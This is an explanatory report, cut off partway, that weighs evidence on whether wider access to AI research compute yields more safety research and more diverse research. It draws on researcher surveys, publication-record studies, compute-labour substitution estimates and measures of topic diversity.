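# Does broader access to AI research compute make AI research safer and more diverse? The evidence

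## The claim and the steps it depends on

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of data. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes thousands of GPUs running for weeks or months. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours.

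The compute divide is the gap in compute between the large AI companies and other researchers, mostly academics. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s (Nvidia GPUs used as a standard unit of compute), with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Nagar and Eaves's *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025) estimates that the pilot of the US government's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers across the country computing time, offered the equivalent of roughly 5,000. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, so it is fairer to compare the pilot with the other half, which is still some 170 times its size.

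### Forms of access

An access programme is any scheme that gives researchers compute they do not own, and an allocation is the amount it awards to one project. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls government-funded compute "public compute".

The most direct form of broader access is the shared cluster, a bank of linked GPUs on which researchers apply for time. The UK's AI Research Resource has clusters at Cambridge and Bristol that British researchers use free of charge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). Shared clusters can also be small. Cochin University of Science and Technology in India has opened its 24 GPUs to other institutions for a fee, according to Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch*.

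Cloud credits are prepaid time in a commercial data centre. Model credits pay for use of a company's finished model, which stays on the company's machines while the researcher sends it questions and gets answers over the internet. Some programmes add datasets. The plans for NAIRR included access to certain government-held data.

These forms support different research. A researcher with model credits can test how a frontier model behaves but usually cannot examine its internals. Someone with time on a cluster can take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and examine its internals, alter it and run it thousands of times. Counts of "access" often mix the two. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten programmes. Six gave credits of some kind, two gave seats on a company's paid service, only one gave computer time itself, and one gave a mixture.

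### What the advocates say

In June 2022 the UK government called for evidence for its *Future of Compute Review* (2022), which examined the country's computing needs. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), five authors from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a think tank), the University of Cambridge and the AI company Anthropic, replied with a submission also titled *Future of compute review*. It asked the government to look for ways to give academics more compute, especially those working on beneficial applications, safety and security. They argued that whoever has large-scale compute determines the interests and incentives that shape AI, so more compute in universities would improve the scrutiny of commercial research and shift incentives towards longer-term benefits for society. Two of the five worked for Anthropic, one of the companies that such research would examine.

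Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, made a more specific recommendation. Publicly funded compute should go to research that companies are likely to neglect, and they listed four kinds:

- work that scrutinises large models and makes them easier to understand
- work on safety, security and robustness
- open models for problems with little profit in them, such as neglected tropical diseases or languages with few digital resources
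- risky, exploratory research that draws on fields where academics have traditionally led

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted compute schemes that aim at safety work. They did not argue that compute of any kind, given to anyone, will produce it. A general-purpose national cluster that yields little safety research would count against the broad version of the claim but not against the narrow one.

Besiroglu and colleagues gave two reasons for having outsiders scrutinise AI. Academics work at arm's length from the companies, and they are more likely to publish unwelcome results, since a company that does so may reveal trade secrets or hurt its own reputation. Their example was a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, after which one of its authors reportedly lost a job at Google. But they also acknowledged that companies often want to know where their models fail, because more reliable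 models are worth more, and that companies can observe how real users use a system, which academics mostly cannot. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that company papers on generative AI draw far more citations on average than academic ones, and that companies' dominance in total citations is even greater in safety and reliability research. The case for outside scrutiny therefore depends on outsiders finding or publishing things that companies would not.

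Researchers need hardware to scrutinize a model even when the model is free. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), another reply to the same call for evidence, gave the example of BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters. Running it takes more than 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a single researcher's computer has, and a machine that could hold it cost over $199,000 at launch.

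The claim also holds that broader access makes AI research more diverse. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, an opinion piece, argued that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and that access to the tools gives them more say in which problems AI addresses. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argued that breadth also matters for safety because "Safety is error correction", and error correction needs many people who are free to challenge assumptions. He called for a research commons with frontier-scale compute, but expected it to find neglected lines of research partly because it would still be poorer than the biggest companies. If scarcity pushes researchers towards unusual ideas, more compute could narrow the range of research as well as widen it. Besiroglu and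 colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They list the diversity of academic research among the causes of the compute divide, because much of that research does not need large machines.

### Five steps

For wider access to produce more safety research, five things have to be true.

1. Compute is a binding constraint: researchers would do more work, or other work, if they had more of it.
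2. Access reaches people who lacked it.
3. Those people then produce more research, or different research.
4. Some of that research is safety research.
5. It would not have happened otherwise.

The argument that broader access to compute makes AI research safer fails if any of its steps fails. The argument that it makes research more diverse requires less, because the new work does not have to be about safety.

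The British minister for AI said in January 2026 that a lack of computing power had too often held researchers back, but a survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that compute was not their primary or only constraint. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) pointed to time as another scarce resource, particularly for staff with heavy teaching loads and little help in applying for grants. Access to more compute also does little for a laboratory that has no engineer to run large jobs.

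Access can also fail to reach the researchers it is meant for. Allen and Taufer reported that the most research-intensive US universities supplied about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. An award may also go unused. Lavinda, a chemist, traced one award of 25 seats for a scientific team at a US university that required staff to clear even free AI tools with the IT department. Eighteen days after the request, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case reported by the award-holder, but seven of the ten programmes in the same paper published no measure of use or results, so a reader of their documents could not tell whether an award was idle or productive.

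If researchers do get more compute, there is some reason to think it changes what they work on. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reported that Andrew Dai left Google after concluding that he would never get enough computing power there to build AI that understands images better. If compute affects the choice of projects at a company that makes its own chips, it probably does so in universities too. But researchers with a new allocation may equally run their old experiments faster or at a larger scale, and publish the same findings with better results.

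A programme can do moderately well at every step and still achieve little. If it makes 100 awards and half of those remaining drop out at each of the five steps, about three are left.

### What counts as safety research, and as diversity

Safety research aims to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), robustness (keeping a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). Heim and Anderljung gave a similar description: research into how AI systems might unexpectedly fail or cause harm, and what people can do about it. Its usual counterpart is capability research, which makes models stronger.

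Safety research is hard to separate from research that improves performance. A team might train a driving system's camera software on pictures full of rain and glare so that it misses fewer pedestrians in bad weather. If the training also raises the software's score on ordinary pictures, a manufacturer might adopt the method to launch its product sooner. Defined by purpose, this is safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) defines the term by effect, as research that makes models less likely to cause harm. By that definition, the answer depends on whether the fewer misses per mile outweigh the earlier launch and the extra miles, which nobody can determine from the team's paper alone. Purpose is therefore the practical rule for counting papers. It makes sense to count such a paper as safety research and record that it also improves performance, so that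 readers can see the total with and without the mixed cases.

Counting safety papers by their purpose has its own problems. When a programme reserves compute for safety, applicants have a strong reason to describe their projects as safety work. The count also includes papers that may do harm, such as one that publishes a new way to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Such a paper is meant to expose a weakness, but attackers can read it too. So a rise in the number of safety papers does not by itself make AI systems safer.

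"More diverse" can refer to participants, meaning how widely research is spread across people, institutions and countries, or to topics, meaning how widely it is spread across questions and methods. One can increase without the other. If a programme gave GPU-hours to fifty universities that had never worked on language models, and all fifty adapted the same open-weight model to the same standard test, participation would widen a great deal but the range of questions would hardly change. It might even shrink, if some of the fifty dropped a more unusual project to take part. Something similar happened after Google released its language model BERT in 2018. Many teams could afford to work with it and did, and by 2021 about 3 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, studied BERT or ran experiments on it. One rich university whose ten laboratories pursue ten unrelated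 questions would have far less diversity of participants than the fifty, but more diversity of topics.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened with access and what would have happened without it. Researchers cannot observe the second, so they have to estimate it, usually from people who did not get access.

Suppose a charity can give 10,000 GPU-hours each to 20 of its 40 applicants, and a panel picks the strongest. Over the next two years, the winners publish an average of three papers each and the rejected applicants 1.5. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the compute, because the panel chose better researchers, who would have published more anyway. This is selection bias, in which a difference between the people who get a resource and those who don't is mistaken for an effect of the resource.

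The same doubt applies to most comparisons between rich and poor laboratories. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited work. This correlation could arise because compute improves the work or because strong groups attract both compute and citations.

One way to correct for this is to compare how much each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that in the two years before the awards, the future winners published two papers each and the rejected applicants published one. The winners' output then rose by one paper and the rejected applicants' by half a paper, so the estimated effect falls to half a paper. That estimate assumes that, without the compute, both groups would have added the same number of papers. But both groups' output grew by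 50 percent, so if they would have grown by the same percentage without the compute, the compute had no effect.

A natural experiment avoids this problem because circumstances, rather than the researchers' merit, decide who gets the resource. Suppose the charity splits its 20 winners between two machine rooms by surname, and the builders finish one room a year late. For that year, ten winners have compute and ten equally promising ones are waiting. Comparing these two groups is far more reliable than comparing winners with rejected applicants. But with only ten people in each group, a single prolific author could produce the whole difference, and the comparison covers one year, while a large project may take three.

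The effect on safety research has to be measured separately from the effect on total output. If twenty winners each produced half an extra paper on average, there would be ten more papers in total, but safety output could still fall if some winners set aside safety projects that needed little compute for capability projects that needed a lot.

Programmes seldom collect the data such comparisons require. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) reports that, in a survey for the first evaluation of the UK's AI Research Resource, around two-fifths of users credited their access with new innovations, products or services. That figure relies on users' own judgements of what they would have managed without access. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to plan early for a clear baseline, a record of how things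 stood before the intervention began.

Whether providing compute helps also depends on what it is compared with. Heim and Anderljung asked whether researchers would do better with money to spend as they saw fit, on staff, data or compute. They saw reasons to provide compute directly, since university purchasing rules can make it hard to buy and a national body can negotiate lower prices. In the charity's case, half a paper per winner would be a gain over giving nothing, but it might be less than the winners would have produced if the charity had spent the same sum on research assistants.

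## Is compute what holds researchers back?

Almost every researcher would take free GPU-hours, so wanting more compute doesn't show that compute is what limits their work. Whether it does depends on the other things a project needs, chiefly data and skilled people (usually called "talent" in surveys). Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys in which researchers report on their own projects. Surveys are good at showing what researchers notice running short, but much weaker at showing what they would do with more of it.

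### What researchers told CSET

Proposals for NAIRR in the United States put its cost at $2.25 billion, on the belief that access to compute is vital to progress in AI. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues tested that belief for CSET in *Resource Democratization* (2024) by asking researchers. They compiled one list of 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and another of 3,894 people in industry, whom they found on LinkedIn by job title or because they did technical work at one of 46 AI start-ups.

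Most of the invitations went out in June 2022. 533 people replied, and 410 of them finished the questionnaire. That is under 2 percent of the names on the two lists, and people who answer a questionnaire about compute may not be typical. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

Respondents rated what had mattered to the success of their project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, against 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. Few people would call skill unimportant to their best work, so this question is biased towards talent. Respondents also answered a more demanding question about what they would pay for first if their current project's budget doubled. About half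 (52 percent) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

The survey also asked how often, over the past two years, a shortage had made respondents reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because of compute. But 76 percent had revised a project at least "sometimes" because of insufficient compute, about as often as for lack of people. A shortage of compute seems to have led to smaller experiments more often than to cancelled ones.

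Respondents who already used the most compute did worry about it. The more GPU-hours a respondent's largest project had taken, the more they feared that a shortage would limit their future work, and academics at the top of the range were the most concerned. In CSET's report on the survey, heavy users were also more likely to put compute first when allocating a larger budget. Heavy users are also the most likely to apply to a national cluster and to know how to use one, so Gelles and colleagues warn that offering compute to researchers in general could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

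We don't know whether safety researchers resemble the heavy compute users or everyone else, because the survey sorted people only into computer vision, language processing, reinforcement learning (training by reward), robotics and "other".

Academics in the survey reported spending much less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but there was no meaningful difference in the GPU-hours used. This is partly because 82 percent of academics used on-premises machines, which their institutions had often already paid for, compared with 52 percent of industry researchers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* likewise found no strong correlation between computing resources and whether research was academic or industrial.

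This does not refute the compute divide. The industry list included many kinds of machine learning engineers, not just the few who train frontier models, and an academic may well use as much compute as an ordinary engineer at a large company. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access over the previous two years. But they were no more worried about the next decade, and most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

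Respondents most often chose grants (325 people) when asked which forms of government help they would find useful, followed by compute (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). Grants can pay for any of the other three. One respondent argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need and should let researchers decide.

### What academics can train

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found more discontent. In April 2024 they surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries, recruiting them by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. About 60 percent were PhD students. The sample is too small to give precise percentages for a whole profession, and researchers frustrated with their GPUs had more reason to answer.

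The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-supplied respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then the newest type. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and price helps explain why. A machine with eight A100s (the generation before the H100) cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

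At one extreme, a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. At the other, a professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop computer with four GPUs.

Newer figures on how much compute each researcher can use are hard to find. Allen and Taufer still cited the 2024 survey in November 2026. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) compares high-performance computing (HPC) at universities, national laboratories and companies, but it covers only large installations, so it does not show how many GPUs a student can reserve.

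Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of making a model, when it learns from a very large general dataset. Fine-tuning adapts a model that somebody else has already pre-trained. Most of the respondents surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones, and 57 percent analysed models. Only 17 percent pre-trained models of under a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what such hardware can do.

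To see whether more of them could, the team took Pythia, a family of open language models, timed a few steps of its training on different GPUs and calculated how long the full run would take. With default settings, the one-billion-parameter version would need 41 days on four A100s. The best combination of software settings they tried would cut that to 18 days. The table gives their shortest estimated times, in days, for a full training run.

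| Pythia model (parameters) | 4 RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

A well-equipped academic group can therefore pre-train a small language model, which many had assumed was impossible. But most experiments need more than one run. Suppose a group wants to know whether removing violent text from the training data makes a model less likely to produce threats. It might train three models with the text and three without, to check that any difference is not due to chance. At 18 days a run, that would occupy four A100s for 108 days, and it would take more than a year on the desktop GPUs.

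The table also qualifies CSET's finding about GPU-hours. Four A100s finish the one-billion-parameter model in less than a quarter of the time four RTX 3090s take, so an academic and an engineer who report the same number of GPU-hours may have had very different amounts of compute.

Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the whole field suffers when experiments go unrun. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, which rewards the model for pairing each image with the right caption. Controlled experiments did not show until 2023 that the objective mattered less than they had thought. It is a reasonable guess that more compute in universities would have shortened the delay, since such experiments require training several models from scratch.

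### Why both surveys can be right

The two surveys asked different people different questions. Khandelwal and colleagues asked how satisfied researchers were with their compute, but not whether compute was scarcer than staff or data. Someone can be unhappy with a cluster and still need an engineer more. Most of their respondents were PhD students, who rarely have a budget for hiring anyone. CSET surveyed people who had already published in leading journals and conferences, so its academic list left out anyone whom a lack of compute had kept from publishing there. CSET also collected its answers in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT drew many more researchers to large language models.

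The more important explanation is that people choose projects to fit the compute they have. A student with four GPUs learns in the first year which questions that hardware can handle, and never gets as far as designing a study that needs 1,000. In CSET's data, this student would be among the 43 percent who had never rejected a project for lack of compute, even though a shortage had shaped all of the student's work. Gelles and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that researchers who choose compute-heavy fields also come to worry more about compute. One of their respondents wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked".

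That respondent added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects, which is a good argument against the idea that compute limits how much academics produce. Someone with plenty of worthwhile work that needs few GPUs might publish no more if they had extra compute, but it would affect which questions they study. This matters for safety because researchers cannot answer some safety questions on a small machine, such as how a model's dangerous abilities develop during pre-training.

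The surveys give little support to the claim that compute is the main thing most AI researchers lack, but they do support the claim that it limits pre-training and other work on large models. Neither survey shows how many researchers would move to that work if they could, because those who have adapted to limited compute may no longer notice that they have, and so can't report it.

### Estimates of demand

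Demand forecasts may not avoid this difficulty, even though they try to measure the compute that people would use. Salmon describes a 2026 study by the consultancy Technopolis for the UK government that estimated UK demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031. National facilities met about 15 percent of current demand and accounted for just under a third of academic use.

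A GPU that runs nonstop provides 8,760 hours a year, so 33 to 40 billion hours a year would require roughly 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of OpenAI at the end of 2025. If national facilities supplied 15 percent of those hours, they would need at least 560,000 H100s, over a hundred times as many as the NAIRR pilot offered. Either the 15 percent refers to something else, such as the use that survey respondents reported, or the total is far too high.

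The study also warns that its survey probably over-represents current users of national computing facilities because of how invitations were sent. The University of Birmingham's *Your chance to shape funding into national AI and HPC infrastructure*, for example, passed on an invitation addressed to "active users of HPC for AI". *Call for input*, from the trade body techUK, also invited companies that did not yet use such machines but expected to. The questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked for one response from each organisation or research group. Such a survey mainly reaches heavy users, who were the most worried about compute in CSET's results. Lecturers who had never used a cluster, and so might gain most from one, had little reason to reply.

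The estimate covers companies and public bodies as well as researchers, and it forecasts how much compute they would use, not what they would achieve with it. The UK's AI Research Resource had enough capacity to meet demand in its first period of operation, though that has begun to change.

### When compute can buy research labour

When CSET asked about talent, laboratories had to find more people to get more research labour. By 2026, AI agents could write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs with little supervision, so a laboratory could get some of that labour by using more compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks staff chose to hand over.

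OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Taken literally, these answers mean that losing 30 percent of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40 percent of the people, so compute is slightly scarcer. The question was hypothetical, and the staff work at a company with far more compute than any university. Still, their answers differ widely from those in the CSET survey, in which about half of respondents would have spent new money on people first. In a smaller OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

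Agents have replaced some kinds of talent much more than others. At OpenAI, they succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff attributed most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models to people. CSET's figure of 52 percent combined those who would hire researchers with those who would hire programmers or engineers, and of this work, agents can now do mainly the programming.

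Agents are also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. At that rate, a university group would spend $85,000 in about five weeks, which is what Khandelwal and colleagues estimate a machine with four A100s costs. Few academics could pay that without credits from an access programme.

If AI agents make research labour plentiful, the compute for running experiments may become the next shortage. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that compute could matter more as other obstacles shrink. Whether a shortage follows depends on how far labour can replace compute. Researchers might need fewer experiments if they design them better, or every idea might need a large test however good the design.

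Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method uses prices. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the question is how strongly the companies responded. If K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute, their basic model assumes that

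K / H is proportional to (w / r)^σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily a company replaces one input with the other. A value above 1 means that compute and labour are substitutes. A value below 1 means that they are complements, so that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per head.

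They then tried a model in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than compute itself. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments.

The data are not enough to determine which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, every year. That comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the result of zero is especially weak. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites their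 work on whether compute could become a bottleneck, and leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

The distinction is useful for academics even without a reliable number. Khandelwal and colleagues used skill in place of extra compute when they cut a run from 41 days to 18 by tuning its settings. An agent could plausibly do that kind of tuning for a group that has no engineer. But once the settings are as good as they can be, the run still takes 18 days, however quickly the agent wrote the code.

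Compute is scarce even for some researchers at the largest companies. OpenAI staff must apply to senior executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The company's chief research officer disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. If these accounts are right, unusual projects can lack compute even when the total supply is large, so who allocates it matters as well as how much there is.

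Compute and talent also affect each other. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026) argues that computing facilities increasingly influence where researchers choose to work, so a university may lack people partly because it lacks GPUs. Money for people has also become harder to get. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20 percent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and funded 19 percent of applications, down from 26 percent.

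Nobody seems to have asked academics CSET's questions since agents became useful, and OpenAI's figures come from a company unusually well placed to use agents. The talent finding may still hold in universities, where few people can spend thousands of dollars a day on agents. A new survey would need separate questions about compute for experiments and compute for agents, because cluster time mostly provides the first and model credits mostly provide the second.

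## What AI publication records show about compute, participation and topics

Publication records show who published in AI conferences and journals, on what subjects and sometimes with what hardware, whereas surveys record what researchers think of their compute. If a lack of compute keeps people out of AI research or steers them towards particular questions, publication records should show signs of it. All the evidence here is observational, meaning that researchers counted and sorted existing papers rather than giving or withholding compute to see what would happen.

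### Who publishes

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied whether the rise of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large datasets, concentrated AI research in fewer hands. They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. They used the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to identify what photographs show, as the turning point. AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, did so well that it surprised even the organisers, and AI researchers soon turned to deep learning and GPUs. Hardly anyone had expected this shift, so Ahmed and Wahed treated it as a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly made compute much more valuable in AI but not in most other branches of computer science.

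Ten of the conferences cover AI, and 47 cover other fields, such as software engineering and human-computer interaction. A simple difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two groups followed parallel trends before 2012, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They instead used generalised synthetic control, which in effect combines the non-AI conferences into a synthetic counterpart for each AI conference, weighted so that its count of, for example, company papers matches the real count as closely as possible up to 2012. The counterpart's count after 2012 is an estimate of what would have happened without the deep learning boom, and the gap between it and the real count is the estimated effect.

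A paper counts for a group if at least one of its authors works at an institution in that group, so a joint paper by Google and a top-50 university counts once for each. The table gives the estimates, with universities grouped by QS world ranking. The last column repeats the calculation after dividing each paper among its authors.

| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Estimated effect of the 2012 shock at AI conferences | Effect with papers divided among authors |
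|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | no clear effect | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

(For universities ranked 201–300, Ahmed and Wahed write 8 in one passage, but 14 in their introduction and their table.)

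A group with a negative number did not necessarily publish fewer papers than before. AI conferences grew, and the calculation adjusts for each conference's total number of papers, so it mostly measures how papers at a conference of a given size are divided among the groups. If companies and top universities take a larger share, the share left for other groups shrinks. The losses are also spread across many universities. The 200 ranked 301–500 together lost about six papers per conference per year.

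The pattern held up under most of the checks. It remained when Ahmed and Wahed used the 2011 ranking, which deep learning could not have influenced. As expected, they found no effect when they moved the assumed date of the shock to 2009 or when they applied the method to software engineering conferences. With a different university ranking, however, the loss for universities ranked 301–500 was no longer distinguishable from zero.

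These checks cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of the other things deep learning needs. Deep learning's success in 2012 raised the value of GPUs, but also of large datasets and of people who knew how to train neural networks. Technology companies had plenty of data and were hiring. Large companies recruited 180 faculty members from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Large companies outside technology could presumably have afforded GPUs, but they gained nothing detectable. This suggests that money for hardware was not enough by itself, though these companies may not have wanted to publish AI research.

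Ahmed and Wahed tried to tie the result more closely to compute. Using OpenAI's estimates of how much compute each year's best-known models needed, they found that a rise of one standard deviation was associated with 29 more company papers per conference per year, compared with four more for the top 50 universities. But this measure is a single worldwide number for each year, so it doesn't show how much compute any university had. Anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as salaries for machine learning researchers, would give much the same correlation. They also acknowledge that their estimate of the company effect may be too large in later years, because companies' interest in AI may have changed how much they published in the fields that make up the twins.

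Some gaps in participation are older than the compute divide. Between 2000 and 2019, historically Black colleges and universities in the United States published a combined 260 papers at top AI conferences, 157 of them from one institution, while Microsoft published 3,302. The rise of deep learning had no detectable effect on the colleges' output, possibly because it was already so low. More compute might help them now, but a lack of GPUs after 2012 can't explain why they published so little before then.

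### Compute and the academic share

Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, published between 2012 and 2021 and listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and calculated the share of each subfield's papers written only by academics. A 10 percent rise in compute-related words was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the academic-only share, for example from 80 percent to about 78.6 percent. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 percent.

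This measure is weak because of the words it counts. The team took the most common words in abstracts that introduced very large models and kept the ones they associated with large-scale computing. The list includes GPU and FLOPS (a unit of computation), but also "size", "days", "memory", "engineering" and "budget". An abstract about long short-term memory, an older type of neural network that can run on one GPU, would match on "memory". An abstract about shrinking a model to fit on a phone would match on "latency" or "footprint", which are also on the list. But a paper that used 1,000 GPUs adds nothing to the count if its abstract leaves out the hardware, as most do. The list also has "GPT", so a student's paper would count as compute-heavy even if the student only typed questions into that model.

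Besiroglu and colleagues report that the general pattern held under reasonable changes to the list. That is some reassurance, but changing the list does not rule out fashion as an explanation. Authors write about scale when it is fashionable, and companies move into fashionable subjects because there is money in them. Compute-related words and company authors could then increase together even if no academic had ever been short of GPUs.

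The academic-only share is also a flawed measure because it excludes papers that academics write with companies, even though those academics have probably gained compute by collaborating. In Ahmed and Wahed's data, the shock added about 41 joint company and university papers per conference per year, but only eight by companies alone. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that collaboration at leading AI conferences had grown notably since about 2010. This access mostly reached universities that were already well resourced. Companies added 26 joint papers with the top 50 universities for every four with those ranked 301–500.

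Besiroglu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they looked at hardware and models directly. Among papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30 percent of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. So although academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours to CSET, they may not have used similar amounts of compute.

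The team also collected about 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter for compute when they were released. Academic laboratories made about 65 percent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. This is the clearest sign in any of these records that a lack of compute keeps academics out of some work. But it concerns building large models, which few researchers have ever done, and doesn't measure how much academics contribute to studying such models once they exist.

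### How varied the topics are

A narrower set of authors can still study a wide range of questions. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the range of topics directly. From 1.84 million papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review, they picked out the AI papers by subject category and vocabulary. They then sorted these into more than 500 topics using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

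They then used three measures of diversity. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of research on topic i, and d<sub>ij</sub> the distance between topics i and j, which is large if the two rarely appear in the same paper.

- Balance measures how evenly research spreads over the topics. One version is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p<sub>i</sub>², which is higher when research is more concentrated.
- The Rao–Stirling index, Σ p<sub>i</sub> p<sub>j</sub> d<sub>ij</sub> over every pair of topics, also takes account of how different the topics are.
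- The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how much research each one gets.

In a field with four topics, each at distance 1 from the others, an even split of research gives a sum of squares of 0.25 and a Rao–Stirling index of 0.75. If one topic grows to 85 percent and the others shrink to 5 percent each, the sum of squares rises to 0.73 and the Rao–Stirling index falls to 0.27. The Weitzman measure stays the same because all four topics still exist. It can therefore miss the kind of narrowing that people worry about most, in which one approach crowds out the others without eliminating them.

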